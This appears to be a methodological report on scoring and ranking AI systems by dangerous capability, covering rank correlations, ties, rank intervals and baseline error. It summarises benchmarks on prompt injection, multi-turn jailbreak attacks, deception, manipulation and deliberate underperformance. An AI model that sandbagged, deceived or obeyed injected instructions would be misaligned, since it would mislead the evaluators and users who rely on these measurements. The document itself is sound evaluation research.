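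The index then sorts the tools into three groups. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 were "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 were "Amber", meaning they needed individual follow-up. The other 29 required no immediate action. Zakaria reports that more than 60% of the tools in the top group were open source. The groups help evaluators decide which tools to test in more depth, but they don't show which of the 13 Red tools is the most dangerous.

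Outsiders can't check whether a different aggregation rule would move a tool from Amber to Red, because the index doesn't name the tools it assessed. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid giving potential attackers a list, which is a reasonable precaution.

The two indices can't be compared directly because they cover different kinds of system. Concordia AI relies on test results, while the Global Risk Index screens tools before detailed testing and describes them at one point in time. RAND is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, that will assess new tools as they appear and let developers estimate the risk of their own. RAND plans to publish summaries on a public website and reserve the detailed assessments for trusted government users.

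## Measuring how far two rankings disagree

Two aggregation rules can disagree about the order of one pair of systems or of every pair. A rank correlation coefficient measures the extent of the disagreement. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A separate calculation is needed to tell whether the same disagreement would appear if the evaluator ran the tests again with new questions. With test suites of ordinary size, it often wouldn't.

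### Tau, rho and W

The British statistician Maurice Kendall introduced tau (τ) in 1938. It compares two rankings one pair of systems at a time:

*τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs*

With *n* systems there are *n(n − 1)/2* pairs. A τ near 1 means the rankings order almost every pair the same way, and a τ near −1 means they reverse almost every pair. A τ near 0 means they agree on about half the pairs, which is the average result for unrelated rankings. The rankings disagree about a randomly chosen pair with probability *(1 − τ)/2*.

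Spearman's rho (ρ) uses the distance *d* between a system's places in the two rankings:

*ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))*

Values of ρ near 1, 0 and −1 mean the same as for τ, but ρ squares the differences in rank, so one large move counts for more than several small ones. If one of ten systems drops from first place to last and the others each move up one, τ is 0.60 and ρ is 0.45. If the ten systems instead swap places in five neighbouring pairs, τ is 0.78 and ρ is 0.94.

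The table compares three of the rankings from the invented example. Raw means give the order B, C, A; ratios to experts' scores give A, C, B; and geometric means give C, A, B.

| Rankings compared | Pairs in the same order | Pairs reversed | τ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw means and ratios | 0 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Raw means and geometric means | 1 | 2 | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| Ratios and geometric means | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

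For more than two rankings, there is Kendall's *W*. The evaluator adds up each system's places across all *m* rankings, then adds up the squared differences between these totals and their average to get *S*:

*W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))*

*W* runs from 0, when the rankings have no common tendency, to 1, when they are all identical. It is never negative because three rankings can't all be the reverse of one another. In the example, the places add up to 6 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, so *S* is 2 and *W* is about 0.11. For unrelated rankings, *W* averages *1/m*, which is 0.33 for three rankings and 0.10 for ten, so a value of *W* is hard to interpret unless the report also gives *m*.

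Three systems are enough to show how these statistics work, but too few to support a conclusion. Three systems can be ordered in only six ways, so a random ranking has a one in six chance of being the exact reverse of another. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Hernández-Fernández (2012), in *The failure of the law of brevity in two New World primates*, faced the same limit with monkeys that have only a few calls. They calculate that a rank correlation needs at least four items to reach significance at the 5% level, or five if the test allows for correlation in either direction. Even with five systems, only perfect agreement or an exact reversal would be significant in that second test, because swapping one pair of neighbours raises the p-value from 1.7% to 8.3%.

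### Ties

Fixed thresholds often put several systems in the same tier, and τ counts a tied pair as neither the same nor reversed. By number of expert baselines exceeded, B comes first and A and C tie. This doesn't contradict the order by raw means (B, C, A), yet τ is only 2/3. In 1945 Kendall published a version, now called τ_b, that adjusts for ties:

*τ_b = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / √(pairs untied in ranking 1 × pairs untied in ranking 2)*

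Here τ_b is 2/√(2 × 3), or 0.82. It is still below 1 because only one of the rankings separates A from C. If a threshold puts every system in the same tier, as the 50% cut-off did in the example, the denominator is zero and τ_b is undefined.

In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) describe the unadjusted τ as the average result of breaking the ties at random. Here, τ is 1 if C is placed above A and 1/3 if A is placed above C, so the average is 2/3. They recommend the unadjusted τ when one ranking is the reference and the other is checked against it, and τ_b when neither is the reference. τ_b therefore fits better for comparing absolute and baseline-relative scoring, where there is no reference ranking.

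Neither version of τ counts a pair of systems as agreement when both rankings tie them. In an example from *Ties Matter* (2023), one metric gets 1 of 15 pairs wrong and another gets 6 wrong, but the usual versions of τ score the first metric about the same as the second, or lower. If two evaluators both put the same four systems in a "High" tier, they agree on six tied pairs, but those pairs add nothing to τ_b's numerator. A simple remedy is to report the share of pairs that are either ordered the same way in both rankings or tied in both.

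### Disagreement at the top

If the question is which system is most dangerous, a disagreement about first place matters more than one about ninth. A regulator with time for three inspections needs to know which three systems to inspect and can ignore the order of the rest. But τ gives every pair equal weight. With ten systems, τ is 0.96 whether two rankings differ only in the order of the top two or only in the order of the bottom two. In the example, the rankings by ratios and by geometric means have a positive τ but put different systems first.

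*A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) shows how misleading τ can be about the top of a long list. It compares five ways of scoring the importance of about four million Wikipedia pages. Two of the methods, counting incoming links and Google's PageRank, shared 18 of their top 20 pages, but their τ was only 0.75 because they ordered the millions of obscure pages differently. Two other methods shared none of their top 20 pages, yet their τ was 0.92. Danger rankings are far shorter, so the effect should be smaller, but a high τ still doesn't guarantee that two rankings agree about the top systems.

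Vigna's solution is to give pairs near the top more weight in τ. Another measure, rank-biased overlap (RBO), compares the top system in each ranking, then the top two, the top three and so on. If *A_d* is the share of the first *d* places that the rankings have in common, then

*RBO = ((1 − p)/p) × (A₁p + A₂p² + A₃p³ + …)*

The evaluator chooses *p*, between 0 and 1, and a smaller *p* puts more weight on the top of the ranking. With *p* = 0.5, first place carries half the weight, so swapping the top two of ten systems gives an RBO of 0.5, while swapping the bottom two gives 0.9998. With *p* = 0.9, the figures are 0.90 and 0.995. An evaluator who picked *p* after seeing the rankings could therefore make the same disagreement look large or small.

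RBO runs from 0, for lists with nothing in common, to 1. Two rankings of the same systems can't score 0, because both include every system once *d* reaches the end of the list. How the evaluator breaks ties also affects the score. Corsi and Urbano found that breaking them by document number inflates the similarity of search results, because the tied documents then appear in the same order in both lists. Listing tied AI systems alphabetically would do the same. For short danger rankings, a regulator may only need to know what share of the top three systems the rankings have in common.

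### Would the order survive a new set of questions?

Once the scores are in, the disagreement between two rules is a matter of arithmetic and involves no chance. The chance is in the scores, because a different set of questions would have produced slightly different ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the items in a test as a sample from all the items that the designers might have written. If a system passes a share *s* of *n* independent items, the standard error, or typical size of the chance variation, is

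*standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n)*

With 100 items per domain, B's standard errors are 4.6 points in biology and 3.7 in cyber offence, and C's are 4.9 and 4.6. If each system answered its own separate items, the standard error of B's lead over C in raw mean would be

*½ × √(4.6² + 3.7² + 4.9² + 4.6²) ≈ 4.5 points*

B's lead over C is 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 11. Even if B's true lead were 2 points, C would score higher in about one repeat in three.

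Evaluators usually give every system the same items, which helps. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so part of the chance variation cancels out of the difference. For two systems with standard errors *SE₁* and *SE₂* on one test, and a correlation *r* between their item scores, the formula is

*standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)*

If *r* is 0.5 in both domains, the standard error of B's lead drops from 4.5 points to 3.2. Given these scores, the lowest possible value is about 2.3 points, which would require C to solve every biology item that B solves, and B to solve every cyber item that C solves. So 100 items per domain are too few to establish the order of B and C, however similar their answers are. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 items, but by Miller's formula for sample size, an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point lead would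 take about 3,900 per domain if the two systems answer different items, or about 2,000 if they answer the same items and *r* is 0.5.

Testing two models on the same items can still greatly reduce the uncertainty in the gap between them. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests of AI agents from records of real use, compared nine models on 107 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 33.5%, with a 95% interval from 28.7% to 38.2%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 29.3%, with an interval from 24.8% to 34.0%. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the 4.2-point lead runs from 1.7 to 6.6 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models had been tested on separate items with the same margins of error, the interval for the lead would have run from about −2 to 11 points.

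Five questions about one laboratory protocol provide less information than five about different protocols, because a system that misunderstands the protocol may miss all five. Miller found that accounting for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test. Repeated attempts at the same item reduce the variance, but only up to a limit. In Miller's example, where item difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, a second attempt at each item cuts the variance by a third, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

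### Resampling and rank intervals

Formulas like these become awkward for complicated aggregation rules, and evaluators can use the bootstrap instead. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) describes it for suites with several tasks. From each task with *N* items, the evaluator draws *N* items at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score. After thousands of draws, the spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on the particular items. To compare two scoring methods, the evaluator would use the same draw for every system, compute both rankings for each draw, and record τ and the top system in each ranking.

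In the example with separate items, raw means and expert ratios would put B and C in opposite orders in only about half of the draws. Switching from raw means to ratios also raises biology's share of the variance in the gap between B and C from 57% to 95%, because dividing by the experts' low biology score magnifies chance errors along with real differences.

An evaluator can also report an interval for each system's rank, as *TraceDance* does using 5,000 resamples. The interval is 1–1 for Claude Opus 4.8, 2–4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 2–5 for the next three models, while the last four models fall between 6 and 9. The data therefore support dividing the models into three groups, but not a full ranking from one to nine.

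Intervals taken directly from resampled ranks are unreliable when systems are nearly equal, which is when people most need them. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, such intervals covered the true ranks 98% of the time when no systems tied, but only 66% of the time when some did. They recommend testing every pair of systems for a significant difference, with a correction for the number of tests, and then counting:

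*best possible place = 1 + number of systems significantly stronger*

*worst possible place = n − number of systems significantly weaker*

These intervals covered the true ranks in 98% of the simulations with ties. In the invented example, no pair differs significantly, so all three systems get an interval of 1–3. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) shows that the bootstrap also works if the evaluator uses it to build intervals for the differences between systems, then derives the ranks from those. An evaluator who wants to single out the top system needs intervals that hold for all the systems at once, because intervals that are each right 95% of the time don't account for the evaluator picking the winner after seeing the scores.

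The result also depends on what the evaluator resamples. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) analysed 15 models on 57 exam subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated each of the 570,000 combinations as a separate observation, every model had a definite rank. When they treated the subjects as the sample, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. On the virology questions alone, hardly any of the 15 models differed significantly. A dangerous-capability suite with three domains has too few to treat as a sample, so its rank intervals can account for uncertainty from the choice of items but not from the choice of domains.

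With enough items, even a trivial lead becomes statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin in advance, such as 2 percentage points, and ranking one system above another only if the evidence shows a lead larger than that.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as large as the real one. To test B's lead over C on shared items, the evaluator swaps the two systems' results on a random selection of items, recalculates the lead, and repeats this many times. If the systems were equally capable on every item, the swaps would make no systematic difference. When *b* of *m* random swaps give a lead at least as large as the real one, a safe p-value is *(b + 1)/(m + 1)*. The added 1 keeps the p-value above zero, as *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) recommends, because no finite number of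 random swaps can show that a result is impossible by chance.

Evaluators can test τ for significance in the same way, by shuffling the names in one ranking. A significant result would show that the two rankings are related, which is unsurprising when both come from the same raw scores, but not that they agree well enough to be interchangeable.

It would be more useful to compare the disagreement between methods with the disagreement within one method. The evaluator splits the items into random halves and ranks the systems by raw means on each half. If τ between the two rankings is 0.6, the test is too noisy to expect much better agreement between two different methods. The evaluator then ranks by raw means on one half and by expert ratios on the other, and repeats both comparisons over many splits. If τ is consistently lower between methods than within either one, the choice of method is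 adding to the disagreement. Both comparisons need separate halves because, if two methods were applied to the same items, the same chance errors would affect both and make them look more alike than they are.

### Uncertainty in the baseline

The calculations so far treat the experts' scores as exact, but these scores often come from only a handful of people. Suppose ten experts took the biology test in the example, and their scores averaged 22% with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% interval for the average of all such experts would run from about 11% to 33%. System A's biology ratio, which is 2.0 on the published baseline, could then be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.9.

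The ratios of B and C would rise or fall with A's, so separate error bars on the three would overlap even though the order within biology stays the same. But the error does change how much biology counts in a ranking across domains. With the cyber baseline at 80%, A leads the ranking by mean ratio only if the biology baseline is below 32%, which is just inside the interval. Above that, C leads. More test items for the AI systems wouldn't reduce the uncertainty, which comes from having only ten experts.

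Rankings by mean difference from the experts or by geometric mean don't depend on the baselines, so an error in a baseline can't change them. Ranking by the number of baselines exceeded is more sensitive to such errors. B scores 84% in cyber and the experts average 80%, but if the experts' true average were 85%, B would lose its lead and tie with the other two systems.

An evaluator can include this uncertainty by resampling the experts as well as the items, and by using each draw of items for both people and AI systems. But resampling can cause problems when it is used to put tasks on a common scale. Longjohn and colleagues take the highest and lowest scores in any bootstrap sample as the upper and lower references. More draws tend to produce more extreme scores, so the references, and therefore each task's weight, depend partly on the number of draws.

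### What a report must publish

For someone else to repeat the comparison, or to try a different rule, a report needs to include:

- each system's result on every item and every attempt, with the testing conditions and budget
- which items belong together, such as questions about the same protocol
- the same item-by-item results for each person in the baseline, with their qualifications and the resources they could use
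- the full aggregation rule, including weights, cut-offs and the treatment of zeros and ties
- both complete rankings, with τ_b and a measure of agreement at the top, including the chosen *p* or number of places
- an interval for each system's place, with the method and what the evaluator resampled

This doesn't require publishing dangerous questions. A developer can label the items by number and release only the passes and failures. If even that would disclose too much, Miller recommends publishing the difference between each pair of systems, its standard error and the correlation between their scores. With those figures for each domain, an outsider could calculate any weighted lead and its standard error, as long as the domains use separate items. The outsider couldn't resample the items, though, or check for clusters that the developer had missed.

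## What published comparisons have found

No study appears to have ranked the same AI systems by dangerous capability using both fixed thresholds and per-domain baselines. Amazon's uplift study tested only one model, and Concordia AI's and RAND's indices each use a single rule. The closest evidence comes from studies that re-ranked the same models after changing something else, such as the questions, the behaviour tested or another part of the scoring.

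Two documents from 2025 use both methods without comparing them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examines Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared the model's chemistry and biology scores with those of other Gemini models. The review also compares the model's scores with those of human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison gives readers a much better idea of how dangerous the model might be, but it doesn't change how the Gemini models rank on any one test.

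*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) bases its warning levels partly on expert scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. It puts the expert baseline at 60.5% in biology and 43.3% in chemistry. The levels also require models to refuse at least 80% of harmful requests, so they mix capability with safeguards. A model that scored 50% in both subjects would be above the expert baseline in chemistry and below it in biology. If an evaluator used the expert scores alone as thresholds, fixed thresholds and per-domain baselines would always agree about which baselines a model had passed. The two methods could still rank models differently, because only the ratio of a model's score to the baseline reflects how far the model is above or below it.

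### Two scores from the same answers

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, come closest to a direct comparison. They tested twelve commercial models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi families, released between March 2023 and August 2026. Each model answered 3,773 four-option questions, about half in biology and half in chemistry, and the researchers scored the answers in two ways. The raw score is the percentage correct. For the adjusted score, they gave each question a difficulty, which depends on how many of the twelve models got it right, and then found the ability that best fitted each model's answers:

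*probability of a correct answer = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))*

The 0.25 allows for lucky guesses. The difficulties depend on how the other models did, so the adjusted score is a kind of baseline-relative score, with AI models as the baseline instead of people. The raw score is absolute but has no threshold, so the study tests only part of the question.

Within each subject, the choice of score hardly mattered. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between raw and adjusted scores was 0.986 in biology and 1.000 in chemistry. When Jin and colleagues pooled the biology and chemistry scores into one list of 24, it fell to 0.819. They don't explain the drop, but their results do. The models averaged 80.0% in biology and 71.1% in chemistry, and the adjustment removes that gap, so the same percentage earns a higher adjusted score in chemistry. Five of the models show the effect:

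| Model | Biology, raw | Chemistry, raw | Biology, adjusted | Chemistry, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.7% | 77.1% | 1.20 | 0.82 |
| Kimi-K3 | 86.5% | 77.5% | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.7% | 71.2% | 0.77 | −0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.3% | 73.7% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 78.6% | −0.37 | 1.11 |

Claude Opus 4.8's raw scores in biology and chemistry are almost equal, but its adjusted scores are below the group's average in biology and well above it in chemistry.

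The list of 24 compares some models' biology scores with other models' chemistry scores, so it isn't a ranking of models. Whether the drop to 0.819 matters therefore depends on how an evaluator combines each model's two scores. If the evaluator averages them, raw and adjusted scores give nearly the same order. Of the 66 pairs of models, only Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.4 swap places, and the adjustment breaks a tie between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. But if the evaluator ranks each model by its stronger subject, Claude Opus 4.8 moves from eighth on raw scores to third on adjusted ones, because that rule compares biology scores directly with chemistry scores.

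The averages barely changed because in 51 of the 66 pairs, one model has the higher raw score in both subjects, so the scoring rule can't change their order. Dividing each subject's raw scores by the twelve models' average reverses no pairs and only breaks the same tie. The result is the same with baselines that differ as much as the expert scores on WMDP.

The choice of questions mattered more. Only 304 of the 3,773 questions concern specific hazards, and the rest test background science. A ranking on those 304 has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ranking on the full set, which sounds like close agreement. The same four models lead both lists, but in very different orders:

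- All questions: GPT-5.5, Kimi-K3, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.
- Hazard questions: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Kimi-K3.

Five of the six pairs among the four systems are reversed. Chance could explain much of this, since the first three are within 1.3 percentage points of each other on the hazard questions.

The knowledge scores may also reflect safeguards. An empty reply counts as a wrong answer, so a filter that blocks biology questions would lower a model's score without reducing its knowledge. That might be why Claude Opus 4.8 scores lower in biology than the older Opus 4.5. FUSE also provides little evidence about combining very different domains. Its cyber offence trial covered three models, all of which answered at least 98.7% of the knowledge questions correctly.

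### Knowledge, defence and harm

Jin and colleagues define dangerous capability more broadly than most evaluators do. They measure knowledge, "defence" (how well a deployed system holds out against a persistent attacker) and "harm" (how usable its answers to hazardous questions are). The defence score measures safeguards, so only the knowledge score and part of the harm score measure what a model can do.

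To measure defence, an AI attacker pressed each model through five rounds of conversation in 298 scenarios, changing its approach according to the replies. To measure harm, the researchers asked 200 open-ended questions and had an AI judge rate the severity of each answer that the model gave. They then compared the rankings of the twelve models:

| Measures compared | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
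|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and defence | 0.557 | 0.022 to 0.875 |
| Knowledge and severity | 0.469 | −0.217 to 0.852 |
| Defence and severity | 0.326 | −0.283 to 0.782 |

The intervals are so wide that the true links could be anything from negligible to strong, and none is significant once the researchers correct for multiple comparisons. In the first correlation, a high defence score means a safer system, so the more knowledgeable models tended to be better protected and would tend to place lower in a ranking by weak safeguards. There are big exceptions. For example, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost tied on knowledge but scored 89.9 and 60.2 for defence.

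Jin and colleagues also calculate an expected harm for each model, which is the share of questions it answers multiplied by the average severity of the answers. The resulting ranking depends heavily on how empty replies are scored. Some Claude models often return nothing, apparently because a filter outside the model drops the reply. If empty replies count as refusals, Claude Opus 4.8 ranks tenth of the twelve models for expected harm. If they are assumed to be as harmful as the replies that got through, it ranks first. The two rankings use the same replies, but their rank correlation is only about 0.20. Counting empty replies as refusals comes closer to ranking the services people can use, while the other method comes closer to ranking the models without their filters.

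The severity scores are hard to take at face value. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 44% of the chemistry questions right and GPT-5.5 got 79.5%, yet the judge rated their answers almost equally severe, at 69.6 and 72.8 out of 100.

### When an AI model does the marking

The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. To check it, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 of the defence conversations and 50 of the answers to hazardous questions without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's scores averaged 23.8 points higher than the experts' for defence and 18.4 points higher for harm. But its rankings largely matched theirs, with rank correlations of 0.78 for defence (95% interval 0.62 to 0.88) and 0.63 for harm (0.38 to 0.79).

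An offset of that size makes a fixed threshold useless. If a regulator required a defence score of 70, the same conversations would fail on the experts' average of about 59 and pass on the judge's 82.5. A ranking can still be correct if the judge inflates every model's score by the same amount.

The judge overrated defence by a median of 3.5 points on conversations that the experts called safe and 46 points on those they called unsafe, making weak defences look much stronger than they were. This narrows the gaps between the models' scores without necessarily changing their order. Favouritism towards GPT models is a bigger problem for a ranking. On harm, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than five other AI judges did on average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for the other families. All twelve models' severity scores lie within 8.6 points of one another,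 so a bias like this can easily reorder them. The rank correlation between the judge's ranking and one from the five other judges was 0.988 for defence but only 0.776 for harm.

### Rankings of safe behaviour

Findings in recent studies differ most strikingly on how safely models behave as agents, when they can use tools and take actions. The agent studies mostly measure propensity and safeguards, not capability.

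*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2026) compared twelve models on four tests. AgentHarm gives a model harmful tasks to carry out. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide malicious instructions in material that the model reads while working. ODCV-Bench gives the model a target and checks whether it breaks rules to reach that target. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result on ODCV-Bench but tied for the worst on AgentDojo. Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so there was no sign that the tests agreed on which models were safer.

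InjecAgent, one of the four tests, contributed almost nothing to that figure. *W* covers the eleven models with results on every test, and ten of them resisted all 50 InjecAgent attacks while the other resisted 49. The value of *W* therefore depends on how ties are treated. If tied models each receive the average of their places, the rounded scores in the paper give a *W* of about 0.19. That is still below the 0.25 that four unrelated rankings would average, so the conclusion does not change.

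Noise probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement, because the rankings from four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces agreed closely, with τ_b between 0.76 and 0.92. The tests seem to disagree because they measure different things. For example, a model that refuses to commit fraud won't necessarily notice a hidden instruction in an email. This difference is a good reason not to substitute one safety score for another, but it doesn't show what would happen if an evaluator scored a single behaviour in two ways.

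Small samples can also create patterns that aren't there. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared AgentHarm with R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones. Among seven models, there was an apparent trade-off: those better at recognising harmless records were less safe on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even the 18-model result is uncertain, because leaving out a single developer could move the correlation anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39. FUSE's correlations between knowledge, defence and severity are based on only twelve models.

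The same audit contains a clear case of a scoring rule changing a ranking while the test and the answers stay the same. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a share *π* of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

*F1 = 2π / (1 + π)*

In R-Judge, *π* is 0.527, so the program would score 0.690 and beat five of the 21 models. Wang and colleagues also report specificity, the share of harmless records that a model labels harmless, and balanced accuracy, the average of specificity and the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe. Across the 18 models, the two scores have a rank correlation of about 0.70. GPT-4.1-nano, for example, ranks sixth by specificity but 15th by balanced accuracy.

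Some of these safety scores partly measure incompetence. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Of the 18 models tested, Llama 3.1 8B scored as the safest, and it had the second-lowest score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. An evaluator who read AgentHarm as a test of good behaviour would overrate the safety of a weak model.

### Real scores under two rules

*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports "safety rates" for 14 models on nine tests, most of which concern deception, manipulation or deliberate underperformance. Ten of the models are first or tied for first on at least one test. GPT-4o is first or tied for first on four in the paper's table, although the text says that no model leads on more than two. Kimi-K2-Thinking has the best overall score but ties for last on manipulation.

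Only the WMDP column clearly deals with dangerous knowledge, and it probably reflects refusals too. Kimi-K2-Thinking's safety rate in that column is 93%. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the questions right, so a lack of knowledge alone could hardly produce a rate that high.

The published results allow both kinds of scoring on real data, although they measure safe behaviour and the baseline comes from other models. DeepSight's overall score is the plain mean of the nine percentages. Dividing each percentage by the 14 models' average on that test and then averaging the ratios gives a ranking whose rank correlation with the original is 0.79. Kimi-K2-Thinking drops from first to seventh, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drops from fifth to tenth, and GPT-4o takes first place.

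Most of the change comes from the manipulation test. The models averaged 18.8% on it and 96.7% on the easiest test, so dividing by these averages makes a point on manipulation count about five times as much as a point on the easiest test. Kimi-K2-Thinking's score of 1.1% on manipulation is largely hidden in a plain mean.

The same calculation on FUSE's knowledge scores reversed no pairs, because FUSE's two baselines, 80% and 71%, are close together and models that knew more biology usually knew more chemistry too. If dangerous capabilities are generally correlated in this way, the choice between absolute and baseline-relative scoring will matter less than the invented examples suggest.

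### Is there one general ability?

In ordinary capability tests, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Researchers measure this with factor analysis and similar methods, which look for a few underlying factors that could explain why scores rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for economic benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

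The size of the factor depends on which models and tests are included. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, used a much more varied set of benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and found that the first component explained only about half the variation. Even *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of just 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, though that may be based on very few models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier studies that found different numbers of factors. One of them, with 29 models, found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, although comprehension was moderately correlated with the other two.

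Benchmarks rank AI models somewhat differently. If they all measured one ability without noise, their rankings would be identical, and any sensible way of combining them would give that same ranking. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that two tests order about one in four pairs of models differently. FUSE has similar results, with a rank correlation of about 0.70 between its biology and chemistry rankings, which order 15 of the 66 pairs differently.

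A general factor is also least helpful for comparing models of similar general ability, which are the comparisons that matter most. Much of the agreement between tests comes from the gap between old and new models, and a regulator doesn't need an index to expect GPT-5.5 to beat GPT-3.5-Turbo at nearly everything. In FUSE, leaving out the three models released before December 2024 lowers the correlation between biology and chemistry from 0.70 to 0.30, and scores in the two subjects then order 14 of the remaining 36 pairs of models differently. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop is in the expected direction. When models are close in general ability, their order depends on their particular strengths and on the weight the scoring rule gives each domain.

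It's also unclear why the general factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all kinds of tasks, so developers can't improve one skill without improving the rest. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Epoch AI also found a second, much weaker pattern in the scores. Several Claude models stand out on it, being good at tasks that involve acting on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

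The difference matters for danger rankings because, in a contingent world, a developer could leave hazardous biology out of a model's training or train a model specially for hacking. The model's general score would then be a poor guide to how dangerous it was in that domain.

### Whether capability indices cover dangerous domains

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anterola and colleagues used for their threshold on AI research, draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI works out how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models that have taken several of them, and gives more credit for doing well on the harder ones.

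The index covers dangerous domains unevenly. Epoch AI takes many of the scores from outside leaderboards and developers' reports. The benchmarks scored this way include two on cyber offence, Cybench and ExploitBench, and one on training AI models, PostTrainBench, but none on hazardous biology or chemistry. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can score low while being very capable in its own field. A danger ranking based on the index could therefore place a dangerous specialised model too low.

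For cyber offence, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and compared each model with a moving baseline, the trend since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Some commentators had argued that the two models were equally good at hacking. Epoch AI attributes the confusion to some published results coming from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and to several of the tests being nearly saturated. New, harder tests revealed a gap. In this case, the ranking depended on the choice of tests and the version of the model tested.

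Even within cyber offence, a lead in one skill may not carry over to another. Most of the fifteen benchmarks measure how well a model exploits weaknesses in software. An attacker also has to find those weaknesses, and Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code. The number of newly reported vulnerabilities rose sharply after companies began using Mythos Preview, but the companies were also spending far more on the search, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise was due to the model.

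## Interpreting a disagreement and choosing a rule

When two evaluators rank the same systems differently, the scoring rule is only one possible cause. The others are easier to settle, so it makes sense to rule them out before arguing about the rule.

### An order of checks

Evaluators can first check whether chance could explain a disagreement between rankings. In the invented example, system B has the higher raw mean, but system A leads when scores are divided by the experts' scores. If each system answered a separate set of 100 items per domain, B's 5-point lead in raw mean has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and A's lead in ratios is about as uncertain. Either lead could easily be due to chance. If the same percentages came from about 340 items per domain, both leads would exceed their 95% margins of error, and the evaluators would have a real disagreement to explain.

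When an AI model marks replies, it adds errors of its own. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tests how much these errors affect a biosecurity ranking of 32 models. The researchers used human-labelled replies to estimate how often their AI judge confused refusal with compliance. They then introduced errors at those rates 10,000 times and recalculated every model's risk score. For the eight models they list, the scores moved by at most 1.5 percentage points, and the broad tiers and the riskiest models stayed the same. But GPT-4o, at 25.2%, and DeepSeek-V3, at 24.4%, are so close that the judge's errors alone could make them swap places.

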